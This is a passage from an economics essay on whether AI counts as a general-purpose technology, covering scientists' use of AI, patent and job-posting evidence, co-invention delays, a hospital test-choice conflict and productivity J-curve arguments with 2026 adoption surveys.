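Scientists' opinions of AI vary with the survey question. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 98% expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, most often because it would speed up research tasks. But an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which only 22% of US researchers thought AI would improve the quality of their work. These answers are compatible, because someone can expect faster research without expecting better research, but people who sign up for a ChatGPT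 plan are also presumably more enthusiastic than most. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also each have an interest in the results of their own studies.

### More ideas than anyone can test

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of the 637 scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, as Hall (2026) points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The survey also can't show that AI caused these changes, since a laboratory's backlog may grow because it lost staff or funding.

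If AI is causing the backlog, the backlog's significance depends on the quality of the ideas. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 drug candidates a year, and 5 of them work. If AI doubles the list of candidates without improving it, the laboratory still finds 5 drugs a year and its backlog grows. If AI picks better candidates, so that 10 in 100 work, the laboratory finds 10. To serve as a method of inventing in drug research, AI therefore has to help scientists choose among ideas as well as produce them.

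There is some evidence that models are poor at choosing experiments. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated hypotheses related to their own published papers for novelty, feasibility of testing and likelihood of being true. Some of the hypotheses came from the papers and others from AI. The AI's hypotheses covered a narrow range and tended not to suggest that an effect might be absent. A model that rarely predicts a negative result will be a poor guide to which experiments a laboratory can skip.

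AI may also narrow research as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* that scientists who use AI have more impact, while science collectively concentrates on fewer topics. AI may still encourage invention, but the gain to science could be smaller than the gains to individual scientists suggest.

Checking AI's output takes up part of the time that AI saves. In Hall's article, Codreanu says that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. Checking is harder in some fields than in others. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. AI has now solved several famous open problems in mathematics, but Hall reports no similar acceleration in drug discovery,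 the field from which Cockburn and colleagues took their main example eight years earlier.

The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats validating AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders.

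Testing may not be the only limit. Cockburn and colleagues imagined that a deep network trained on X-ray data could find the double helix structure of DNA at very little cost. Somebody would still have to notice that the structure suggests how living things pass on their traits. Baily and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether models learn the underlying structure of a subject or only useful rules of thumb. Recent results in mathematics make it hard to argue that models have a general inability to reason from principles, but they don't show how well models can discover unknown laws from experimental data.

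### Do adopters' inventions make better models more valuable?

The theory also requires an effect in the other direction, where a better model increases the developer's sales by more when adopters have invented more. A good test would compare customers who had built products or redesigned their work around the previous model with those who had not. If the theory is right, the first group's spending should rise by more after a new model comes out. The studies of how scientists use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't make this comparison.

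The OECD's patent data provide less direct evidence. According to PPC Land, Calvino and colleagues looked for chains in which an invention outside generative AI cites a generative AI patent, and a later generative AI patent then cites that outside invention. The number of such chains rose between 2010 and 2022. The chains show that ideas flow back to generative AI, but their number would rise anyway as the total number of patents grew, and a citation doesn't show that the outside invention made it more profitable to improve the technology.

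Software is a more convincing example. An agent works through a long task in many steps and rereads much of the same text at each one, so it needs far more computing than a single answer does. Baily and colleagues argue that the cost of running models now limits the adoption of agents, so more efficient hardware is especially important for them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, introduced in 2024, produce roughly four times as much text per second as the previous generation for similar power. The invention of agents has raised the return on making models cheaper to run, which is the feedback the theory describes.

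This example is a less clear case of coordination failure, because developers make and use several of the leading coding agents themselves and so keep many of the benefits of both developing and adopting them. Developers know less about what a hospital or a chemical plant needs, and they may not be able to learn it from usage records. If scientists mostly use a model for work it already does well, the records will contain few of the harder problems for which a better model would be most valuable.

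The drug laboratory shows how the feedback could work in an industry further from software. If better predictions raise the success rate from 5 to 10 in 100 tests, a laboratory that runs 100 tests a year finds 5 more drugs, and one that runs 200 finds 10 more, provided the extra candidates are as good as the rest. Better predictions and more laboratory capacity therefore each make investment in the other more worthwhile. The extra tests would also produce data for training the next model, if the laboratory were willing to share it. Before deciding how much to spend on better predictions, a developer would want to know how many tests laboratories will be able to run. That depends partly on whether laboratories buy robots, and they would want to know how good the predictions will be before deciding.

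## Can a general-purpose technology be recognised early, and is the category sound?

Software and drug research give some reason to think that deep learning leads adopters to invent, but they are only two fields. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proposed testing for this effect in economy-wide productivity. Later researchers turned to patents and job advertisements, partly hoping to recognise a general-purpose technology early. Some historians and economists doubt that the category is useful, or that AI belongs in it.

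### The productivity equation

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg start with an outside discovery that makes the technology cheaper to improve. The developer raises its quality, and adopters respond with their own inventions. The total gain includes each side's return on its own research, the benefit that each side's research brings the other, and a further gain that arises only because both sides advanced.

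The earlier numerical example shows this further part. With the value split equally, the market settles at $T = 0.267$ and $z = 0.067$. From there, raising $z$ by 0.1 would add 0.053 to the value the two sectors produce, before research costs. Raising $T$ by 0.1 in both sectors would add 0.213. Doing both would add 0.287, about 0.02 more than the sum of the separate gains.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg express these gains in terms of research spending and put them into a standard formula for productivity growth:

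$$f_t = \lambda + \beta_g C_{g,t} + \beta_A \sum_a C_{a,t} + \beta_{gA}\Big(C_{g,t} \sum_a C_{a,t}\Big) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $f_t$ is the growth of total factor productivity, $\lambda$ is the growth that would occur without research, and $\varepsilon_t$ is an error term. $C_g$ is the developer's research spending, and the sum is the application sectors' total research spending. The coefficients $\beta_g$ and $\beta_A$ measure the total return to each kind of research, including the benefit to the other side. The joint term, $\beta_{gA}$, measures the extra gain when both sides spend.

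The usual version of the formula has a single term for all research, regardless of who does it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg predict that $\beta_g$ will be much larger than $\beta_A$, because the developer's research benefits every sector. They also expect $\beta_{gA}$ to be positive, starting high and shrinking as the technology matures. Comparing countries could then show whether those with better exchange of technical information have higher returns and do more research.

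The first prediction holds only if developers capture a smaller share of the value of their research than adopters do of theirs. Each side stops spending when its own share of the next unit's return no longer covers the cost. If the developer keeps half of the value, as in the example, the last unit either side spends yields two units in total. This is true however many sectors there are, because a developer with more customers also invests more. If the developer keeps only 15%, its last unit yields 6.7 and an adopter's yields 1.2. So a technology could be general-purpose even if the two returns were equal.

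Nobody appears to have estimated the equation. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg left it for later, partly because they didn't know how to identify all the application sectors and find out what each spent on research. Twelve years later, Hall and Trajtenberg's *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (2004) still found relatively little econometric work applying the theory to specific technologies.

Even with better data, the equation would be hard to estimate. Companies rarely record co-invention, such as a hospital's redesign of its admissions procedure, as research. The theory also implies that developers and adopters raise their spending in response to each other, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two in a regression. A successful estimate would need many years of data, so the equation is better suited to explaining a past era than to recognising a new one.

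### What patents can show

A patent cites the earlier patents that it builds on, and the patent examiner has the final say over which ones. If many different fields cite a patent, the invention is probably useful in many places. Hall and Trajtenberg measured this generality as

$$G_i = 1 - \sum_j s_{ij}^2$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the share of the citations to patent $i$ that come from technology class $j$. The measure is 0 if all the citations come from one class and 0.8 if they come equally from five. Hall and Trajtenberg also looked for rapid growth in patenting, for citing patents that were widely cited themselves, and for long delays before citations arrived, since a general-purpose technology takes time to spread.

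A study of the 780 most cited of nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999 found that different measures for identifying general-purpose technologies gave contradictory results. Measures of generality favoured chemistry, partly because the patent office divides chemistry into many closely related classes. Measures of growth favoured computing, while long citation delays mostly picked out older, slow-moving fields such as packaging.

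Hall and Trajtenberg kept only the patents that ranked in the top fifth for their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and later growth in their patent class. Of the 20 patents that remained, 18 concerned information and communication technology, especially object-oriented software and internet commerce. The other two covered absorbable surgical stitches and a process used in papermaking and waste treatment.

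They called this a qualified success because the list fitted their idea of the general-purpose technology of the 1980s and 1990s. But that is weak confirmation, because they had no independent list to check it against. Growth in patenting can also mislead. They note that some semiconductor companies had started to patent more to fend off lawsuits and negotiate licences.

Electricity is a harder test, since almost everyone who accepts the category includes it. In 2004 Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied similar measures to patents from the 1920s, using citations made between 1976 and 2002. Electrical patents had lower generality, fewer citations and shorter delays before citation than patents in other fields. They concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

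Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply convincingly in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that inventors of household machines, radios and computers didn't usually cite electricity as a condition for their inventions, and that much of the redesign of factories was never patented. Moser and Nicholas's data also left out computers and communications. A measure that rejects electricity as a general-purpose technology is probably faulty, in which case it can't be trusted to rule out other candidates either.

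For AI, researchers also have to decide which patents to count. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of finding AI patents among those granted in the US between 1990 and 2019. A keyword search found 67,187, while the patent office's own machine learning method found 595,047. Of the patents found by at least one method, only 1.36% were found by all four.

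Yet all four sets of patents showed growth, generality and links with many other technologies. This could mean that AI has these traits however one defines it. It could also mean that the tests are easy to pass, because other technologies that economists had proposed as general-purpose showed similar trends.

### The evidence from job postings

Patent citations take about a decade to become informative, which is too late for a company deciding whether to invest. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis used job postings instead in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (2022), because employers look for people with the relevant skills before those people produce patents.

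Their data, from Burning Glass Technologies, covered about 202 million online US job postings from January 2010 to October 2019. They classed a posting as research if it asked for skills in research methods or in laboratory, medical or clinical research. About 4.3 million postings, or 2%, did so.

The study covered every technology that appeared both in the "hype cycle" lists the consulting firm Gartner had published since 1995 and as a skill in the job postings. There were 21. Six concerned data: machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing. The others were 3D printing, blockchain, cloud computing, CRISPR gene editing, geographic information systems, the internet of things, nanotechnology, polymer science, quantum computing, radio-frequency identification tags, robotics, service-oriented architecture (a way of building software),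 telecommunications, virtual reality and Web 2.0.

They compared the technologies on four indicators. Two use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when demand for the skill is the same in every industry and close to 1 when a single industry has all of it. A low value therefore means demand is widespread.

| Trait | Indicator | Machine learning in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Gini coefficient of all postings across industries | Less widespread than telecommunications, robotics, cloud computing and service-oriented architecture |
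| Continued improvement | Number of research postings | Highest |
| Continued improvement | Research postings as a share of the technology's postings | Over 10%, higher than for cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications |
| Innovation by adopters | Gini coefficient of research postings across industries | Most widespread |

Machine learning was the only technology near the top on both the number and the share of research postings. Cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications also did well on several indicators. The results gave little support to claims that blockchain, 3D printing, nanotechnology or the internet of things were general-purpose technologies, at least at that stage.

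In this table, machine learning stands for all six data technologies, because employers often asked for them together. In 2019, 54% of postings for natural language processing also mentioned machine learning, as did 36% of postings for data science. Goldfarb and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overlap came from different names for the same tools, newer tools replacing older ones, or tools used together. When they examined the six separately, machine learning and data science clearly met all the criteria, and the others, except natural language processing, met some. They concluded that the general-purpose technology is likely the whole group. This makes sense, since a company can't get much from a predictive model without people who can collect and prepare its data.

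The indicators broadly agreed with patent measures and helped to predict the number of patents five years later, even after controlling for earlier patenting. The share of research postings is the indicator that most clearly separates machine learning from cloud computing, robotics and telecommunications, but it was negatively related to the patent measures, so it is uncertain whether a high share is a good sign.

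The ranking also has no threshold above which a technology counts as general-purpose. Goldfarb and colleagues used telecommunications as a rough benchmark because other studies had classed it as general-purpose, but it was probably more mature than machine learning. A research job posting may show only that scientists use machine learning as a tool. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that many researchers use microscopes without improving them. The postings don't show whether adopters do more research when the technology improves, either.

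The method worked fairly well as an early warning. Machine learning would not have stood out in 2010, but it did by 2019, and the paper appeared nine months before ChatGPT. But Cockburn and colleagues had already made the case by 2018, with much less data on adopters. The method may work less well for foundation models, because a company can now build on one without hiring anyone who knows how to train it.

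### Does economic history need the category?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category helps to explain growth. In passages from 2011 that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that the cotton gin arguably had large effects on productivity despite having a single purpose, and that the felt-tipped pen hardly matters despite its many uses. He also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a class. Looking for one decisive invention can also distort the history. Field thinks the steam turbine was the critical innovation behind commercial electric power, which some accounts credit to the dynamo.

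Evidence on growth strengthens this objection. If general-purpose technologies drive whole eras of growth, electricity should have raised productivity growth wherever factories adopted it. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compared manufacturing in the US, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from electricity.

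Even the American productivity surge of the 1920s has other possible explanations. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), the economist Richard Langlois notes that productivity growth was spread broadly across sectors, and suggests that America's tolerance for "creative destruction" may explain this better than electrification or the car. David and Wright had treated the same breadth as a sign of a common cause, but that cause could be something other than a technology.

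Bekar and colleagues defend the category by separating it from growth. They object to definitions such as that of Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, which require a "protracted aggregate impact". In their view, economists should first identify the technologies by their technical characteristics and then ask what effects they have. They list six characteristics:

- The technology develops together with others that support it.
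- It makes many later inventions possible.
- Some of those inventions transform the economy, politics or society.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It is useful across much of the economy.
- It starts out crude and improves.

The felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify as a general-purpose technology because it has close substitutes. The laser qualifies, although it fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. Bekar and colleagues leave out the generic function, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg treated as central, because they see no point in arguing about what each technology's function is. The steam engine, for example, first produced back-and-forth motion, but its main contribution may have been power that didn't depend on location.

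In a simulation by Carlaw and Lipsey, several general-purpose technologies existed at once. The arrival of a new one had no consistent connection with faster or slower growth, because the effects of technologies at different stages often cancelled out. But when no new ones arrived, research eventually ran into diminishing returns and growth stopped. A general-purpose technology can therefore sustain growth without causing a visible surge.

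This is a good answer to Ristuccia and Solomou, but it makes the category harder to test. The claim becomes that productivity would have been lower without electricity, which nobody can observe. Bekar and colleagues also argue that evidence can prove that a technology is general-purpose but usually can't prove that it isn't, just as failing to find angels doesn't prove they don't exist. They accept, though, that calling a technology general-purpose becomes dubious if researchers can't find all six characteristics.

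Field's doubt about whether general-purpose technologies have enough in common remains partly unanswered. Bekar and colleagues reply that economists usefully divide industries into monopolies and oligopolies, even though real industries vary by degree. That is a fair defence of fuzzy boundaries, but economists keep those categories because they help predict what firms will do. The list of general-purpose technologies that Bekar and colleagues favour includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, and a class that broad gives little guidance on how quickly AI will spread or how it will affect growth.

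### AI as a large technical system

Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, accept that AI is important but think "general-purpose technology" is the wrong description. They prefer "large technical system", a term historians and sociologists use for networks such as railways, telecommunications and electricity supply. Such a system includes its equipment, the organisations that run it and the rules they follow.

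They first argue that AI had many uses but wasn't widely used. In 2019, AI-related jobs made up at most 2.4% of postings in any US sector. In a Census survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. AI also had close substitutes, since a personnel department could do its analysis without it. They also think the main delays came from suppliers, who lacked data, hardware and skilled staff, whereas delays with a general-purpose technology come from adopters.

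Events have weakened these arguments. A quarter of American businesses now report using AI, although the Census asks a broader question than it did then. Adopters can also buy a capable model immediately, so their own reorganisation is now often the slower part. Electricity would not have qualified in 1900 under the argument about substitutes, because most factories could easily have gone back to steam. A technology becomes hard to replace only after adopters have built around it, so this criterion does little to help identify one early.

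Their argument about the structure of innovation is stronger. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one technology at the centre and many sectors around it. AI depends on improvements in algorithms, computing hardware and data, which different organisations control, and each sector needs a different combination. Self-driving cars need accurate algorithms and low-power chips. Drug companies want algorithms whose results can be explained, and they need medical data, which privacy rules may restrict. Progress in AI often combines progress in several of these areas.

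The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a component that has fallen behind the rest of a system. For a drug company, that component might be medical data. A better model would then do little for the company's research, and an agreement with the model's developer wouldn't solve the problem unless it also covered the data.

Underinvestment also gets worse with more parties. If a chip maker, a developer and an adopter each kept a third of the value, each would stop spending on research when the last unit spent still produced three units of total value, compared with two in the earlier example.

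A technology can be both a large technical system and a general-purpose technology. Vannuccini and Prytkova count railways and electricity supply as large technical systems, and Bekar and colleagues count railways and electricity as general-purpose technologies. Calling electricity a large technical system draws attention to the power stations, networks and companies that had to fit together, while calling it a general-purpose technology draws attention to what factories invented once they had power.

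### Is deep learning separate from computing?

If deep learning is only an application of computing, then the general-purpose technology is the computer, and AI companies are among its adopters. Vannuccini and Prytkova give this view some support by arguing that AI mostly replaces older software with more sophisticated software in activities that already relied heavily on computers. Deep learning might then be to computing what unit drive was to electricity, a late and very productive way of using an existing technology. Employers also see a close connection, since in 2019 cloud computing was among the five skills that most often appeared alongside machine learning in job postings.

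The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) associates information and communication technology with the third industrial revolution, and describes AI as likely to be a distinct general-purpose technology and a new method of invention.

Deep learning could be a general-purpose technology in its own right even though it depends on computers. Computers depend on electricity, and economists still treat them as a separate technology. Bekar and colleagues expect general-purpose technologies to overlap in this way, and describe biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics as emerging ones that all rely on computers. Under Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's approach, deep learning would probably also count as separate, because chips and models perform different generic functions.

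Whom adopters need to coordinate with depends on whose decisions determine how good the technology becomes. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved quickly, so AI developers' research matters a great deal alongside better chips, though it has helped less in models trained with little computing power. If better chips were the only source of progress, adopters would need to coordinate with chip makers, and AI developers would matter much less.

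A three-level tree of chips, models and applications seems to describe this better than either extreme. In that tree, AI developers adopt chips and supply models, and coordination can fail both between chipmakers and AI developers and between AI developers and the firms that build applications.

### What survives without the label

The vertical externality doesn't depend on whether economists call deep learning a general-purpose technology, since it could also arise between a developer and the adopters of a technology with only one use. Breadth has little effect on the loss in the numerical example. Total surplus is 37% below the planner's optimum with two application sectors and an equal split, and 31% below with only one sector, where the market reaches 0.198 out of a possible 0.286. The problem of forecasting the other side's next move also remains, since it arises whenever one side has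 to plan around a product the other hasn't finished.

Other conclusions need further conditions. The horizontal externality requires several sectors that benefit from the same improvements. The claim that poor coordination slows growth across the whole economy requires wide use as well as strong complementarity. The theory does not imply that AI will follow electricity's timetable, even if both are general-purpose technologies.

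Goldfarb and colleagues want managers to recognise general-purpose technologies early because they justify joint research with suppliers, universities and even competitors. With other technologies, such collaboration could give away an advantage. But a hospital can decide whether to share its data with a developer without first classifying the technology. It needs to know whether a better model would change what the hospital itself develops, and whether its data would lead the developer to build that model.

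## Why do the gains from adoption arrive slowly?

A hospital that expects a better model to change its work still has to invent the changes. It must decide who orders which tests and how the model's results reach the people who need them, and then retrain its staff. Economists have studied this process, called co-invention, in earlier waves of computing.

### Co-invention in business computing

The classic study is Bresnahan and Greenstein's *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996). In the late 1980s, large organisations ran their payrolls, accounts and reservations on mainframes, which were powerful but hard to use and change. Client/server computing was meant to improve on this by dividing the work between easy-to-use personal computers and larger machines called servers, which held the shared data. Technologists expected a quick switch. The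 mainframe makers' sales and market values did fall quickly, but most of their customers took years to move.

Until 1994, Bresnahan and Greenstein followed 12,545 American sites that had used a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of all such sites. They recorded when each site first acquired a server and when it removed its last mainframe. They then used the software each site ran in 1989 to test several explanations for the delay.

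The sites with the most complicated systems switched last, although according to one theory they should have switched first because they had the most to gain from something simpler. Scientific and engineering sites were the quickest, since their calculations had little to do with how people ran the organisation. The slowest included banks, insurers and state governments, where the computer system largely determined who did what, so replacing it meant redesigning jobs as well as programs.

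The evidence also gave little support to two other popular explanations, that mainframe makers locked customers in and that computing departments obstructed change to protect their own positions. Sites with close ties to their mainframe's maker started late but weren't especially slow to finish. At sites with complex systems, a typical difference in the amount of software written in-house lengthened the wait before the first server by 10 to 15%, but it didn't delay the removal of the last mainframe. A department determined to block the change would presumably have delayed that too.

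Bresnahan and Greenstein infer costs and benefits from the software at each site rather than measuring them directly, so their claim that the sites with the most to gain moved last is partly an interpretation. Some banks may have waited because mainframes were still more reliable for their purposes, which Bresnahan and Greenstein accept was true of some applications.

Bresnahan and Greenstein give two reasons why co-invention is slower than invention. Engineers can draw on a large body of general scientific knowledge, while knowledge about how to organise a business is newer and less systematic. Also, a chip maker can sell the same design millions of times, while each bank has to fit the technology to its own procedures. For a related reason, Bresnahan expected the best uses of computers to take even longer to find than those of electric power. Stanford News quoted him in 1996 as saying that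 making aeroplanes and making bicycles are more alike than Wal-Mart and Stanford are.

The order of adoption slowed the gains further. Others could have learned from the organisations with the most to gain, but those organisations did not go first. An engineering firm's experience was also of limited use to an insurer. Adopters therefore learned less from one another than the number of earlier adopters would suggest.

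AI adoption appears to follow the same pattern. Software companies have adopted AI quickly, while medical secretaries use it far less than you would expect from the tasks they do. Suppliers can also help with co-invention. IBM built its position in mainframes partly by supporting its customers' own inventions, and AI developers offer deployment services for a similar purpose.

### When a better prediction causes a disagreement

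Co-invention costs help explain which organisations can easily adopt a technology. Agrawal and colleagues argue that economists should pay equal attention to what each technology is good for, because this determines what adopters have to invent. The internet made communication cheaper, so companies had to change how they dealt with outsiders. Insurers that owned their sales agencies adopted the internet faster than those that sold through independent agents, who might use an insurer's website to find customers and then sell them a competitor's policy.

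AI makes prediction cheaper, so people have to change how they make decisions. This is difficult when several people share a decision and want different things. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who trained a model on 246,265 visits to a hospital emergency department. The model predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors. Doctors were testing many patients who were unlikely to be having a heart attack and missing others who probably were.

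The hospital has two tests. In cardiac catheterisation, a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart. This test is definitive but invasive, and costs about $28,000. A stress test costs about $4,000 but is less accurate, and a patient who tests positive needs catheterisation anyway. Doctors choose the test for each patient, while administrators decide which tests the hospital offers.

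Agrawal and colleagues roughly estimated how much each option is worth to the two sides. The doctor's figures include the benefit to the patient.

| Patient's chance of a heart attack | Doctor: stress test first | Doctor: straight to catheterisation | Administrator: stress test first | Administrator: straight to catheterisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $135,915 | $122,000 | $1,808 | $1,725 |
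| 50% | $125,450 | $122,000 | $8,558 | $9,250 |
| 99% | $110,799 | $122,000 | $18,007 | $19,785 |

When a patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack, roughly the average in the study, the doctor and the administrator both prefer to start with a stress test. At 99%, both prefer to go straight to catheterisation, and at 1% both would send the patient home. But at 50%, only the doctor wants a stress test. These estimates imply that the administrator would skip the stress test for anyone with more than about a 19% chance of a heart attack, while the doctor would skip it only above about 62%.

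A model that moves many patients from 15% into the 19% to 62% range therefore creates a new conflict. The administrator could resolve it by no longer offering stress tests, since the doctor would then choose catheterisation, but doctors may object and regulators may get involved. The administrator might decide that the model isn't worth the trouble, even though it would improve patients' care.

The figures are only illustrative, but the example shows why a modest improvement in a model can be harder to adopt than a large one. A hospital's internal disagreement can also affect the developer. Agrawal and colleagues note that if nobody uses the early version, the developer may never collect the data needed to make the model accurate enough for the two sides to agree again.

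### Bresnahan's "narrow but deep" AI

Bresnahan (2024) applied these ideas to AI in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, which described AI's early commercial uses as narrow but extremely profitable. Comparable uses throughout the economy would cause a growth boom, but they would require further innovation.

Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a speaker's estimates of AI adoption from an August conference. He said that only a couple of dozen companies, such as Meta and Alphabet, had impressive commercial applications. By his estimate, about 6% of American companies had an AI application that their managers knew about. In the rest, at most somebody was experimenting with a language model.

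The leading companies had an advantage because they were already almost entirely digital. When Facebook gets a better prediction of which advert a user will click, its software can show a different advert immediately, without anyone having to change jobs. Most companies would first need to rebuild their operations around digital data and processes, which Bresnahan calls digital transformation. He found that every path to wider use required this step.

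Carol Corrado, an economist on the same panel, added that companies can't easily copy one another's AI applications. They can get the technology, but each has to collect its own data.

Bresnahan thought that easier access could bring the gains sooner. Personal computers became much more useful to companies in the 1990s, when graphical interfaces let almost anyone use them. AI could spread in a similar way if suppliers built it into software that companies already bought, so that a company wouldn't need its own team of experts.

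Much of this easier access now exists. A quarter of American businesses now report using AI, though the question is broader than the one behind Bresnahan's 6%. Corrado's point about data matters less for foundation models, since a company can use one to draft a contract without first collecting thousands of contracts. It still matters for a hospital that wants predictions about its own patients.

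The need for digital transformation seems to have lasted longer. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) studied whether companies that had adopted remote work during the pandemic later found it easier to adopt generative AI. Companies that offer remote work may be more modern in other ways, so Schubert used differences in remote work that had outside causes, such as competing for staff with employers that offered remote jobs. When a company's share of remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 rose by 10 percentage points, the share of its job postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023 and 2024 increased by at least 0.4 percentage points as a result.

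Remote work led companies to hire more technical and managerial staff. In calls with investors, executives also linked remote work to spending on data systems, cloud computing and security, and later mentioned these again in connection with AI. This is good evidence that earlier co-invention makes later co-invention cheaper. But job postings only show whether a company is hiring for AI, not whether it gained anything.

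### Sowing and reaping

Economists have two main theories of why a general-purpose technology might raise productivity only after a long delay. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), each new generation of the technology becomes useful only once enough complementary inputs have been developed for it. Growth therefore comes in cycles. In the sowing phase, the economy puts resources into developing those inputs while still producing goods with the old technology, so output grows slowly or even falls. In the reaping phase, producers switch to the new technology and output grows faster.

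The theory fits AI well only if the inputs that companies develop remain useful across models. Leading developers now release new models every couple of months, and a company that had to develop everything again for each release would always be investing and never reach the gains. But if a redesigned procedure also works with later models, many releases can belong to one long cycle. A company that has put its records in order will probably benefit for years, whereas one that fine-tuned a model may lose that work when the developer retires the model.

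### The productivity J-curve

The other theory adds an error in measurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, start from the standard way of dividing up economic growth:

$$g_Y = s_K\,g_K + s_N\,g_N + g_A$$

Here $g_Y$ is the growth of output, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth of capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_N$ are their shares of the value of output. The remaining growth, $g_A$, is the growth of total factor productivity.

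Statisticians count machines and buildings as investment but miss most of the value of new procedures, training and organisation. While a company is developing these, its productivity looks too low because statisticians count its costs but miss much of what it produces. Later, the new procedures help produce goods that statisticians do count, and productivity looks too high because the calculation leaves out one of the inputs. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

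Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. In year 1, it takes 10 of them off production to redesign its procedures around an AI model. In year 2, they go back to production, and the redesign raises the company's output to 112 units. For simplicity, assume the redesign is worth the 10 units those workers would otherwise have produced in year 1, and that it lasts one year.

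| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| Value of the new procedures created | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Value of the new procedures used up | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Measured productivity, which is goods divided by workers, falls by 10% in year 1 and then rises by 24% in year 2. True productivity also counts the new procedures, as output in year 1 and as an input in year 2. It stays level in year 1 and rises by about 2% in year 2, which more accurately reflects that the company gave up 10 units to gain 12.

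The year 1 figures would look the same if the redesign were about to fail, so a dip in productivity isn't enough to tell whether the investment is valuable.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues try to use stock prices to estimate the value of the training and reorganisation that come with new technology. If a company buys computers and its market value rises by more than the computers cost, they attribute the difference to that training and reorganisation. This works only if investors value the company correctly. For AI, the estimates could be badly wrong if share prices reflect excessive optimism or the profits of a company with little competition.

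Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to research, software and computer hardware. They calculated that the true level of US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The correction therefore adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates, too little to explain why growth in output per hour slowed from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2016. They also found that AI's effect on measured productivity was still small but growing.

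Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson compare four possible reasons why an exciting technology might coexist with slow growth in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019). People may expect too much of the technology. Statisticians may be missing its benefits, such as free online services. A few companies may be getting most of the gains and wasting much of them fighting over who gets what. The economists prefer the fourth explanation, which is that adopters need more time. They cite research in which the benefits of a company's spending on computers kept growing for about seven years.

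They also show that US productivity growth in one decade is a very poor predictor of growth in the next. Slow growth today is therefore weak evidence that AI will disappoint and no evidence that a boom is coming.

### What companies and statisticians saw in 2026

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the companies used AI, 89% of the executives said it had not affected their company's sales per employee over the previous three years. More than 90% said the same about employment.

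These shares include companies that don't use AI. But even if every executive who reported an effect on productivity worked at a company that uses AI, only about 16% of the companies using AI had noticed an effect.

The executives expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4%, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives predicted a productivity gain of 2.25%. Senior executives know a lot about their own companies, but it is unclear how well they can forecast the effects of a technology that most of them haven't yet seen make a difference. Most of the survey period also came before capable AI agents, so the results may already be out of date.

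National figures are similar. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that AI's effects on total US productivity had so far appeared small. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mostly to changes that came before generative AI spread. The effects on employment were also small and somewhat mixed, but spending on data centres had risen sharply enough to push up some prices. The researchers think most of the transition is still to come and that the eventual effects on productivity will probably be large and long-lasting.

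If AI follows the seven-year pattern for computers, a company that began using ChatGPT at its release in late 2022 would get the full benefit only around the end of 2029. The evidence so far is consistent with both the possibility that adopters need time and the possibility that AI has little to offer them.

### One formula, very different forecasts

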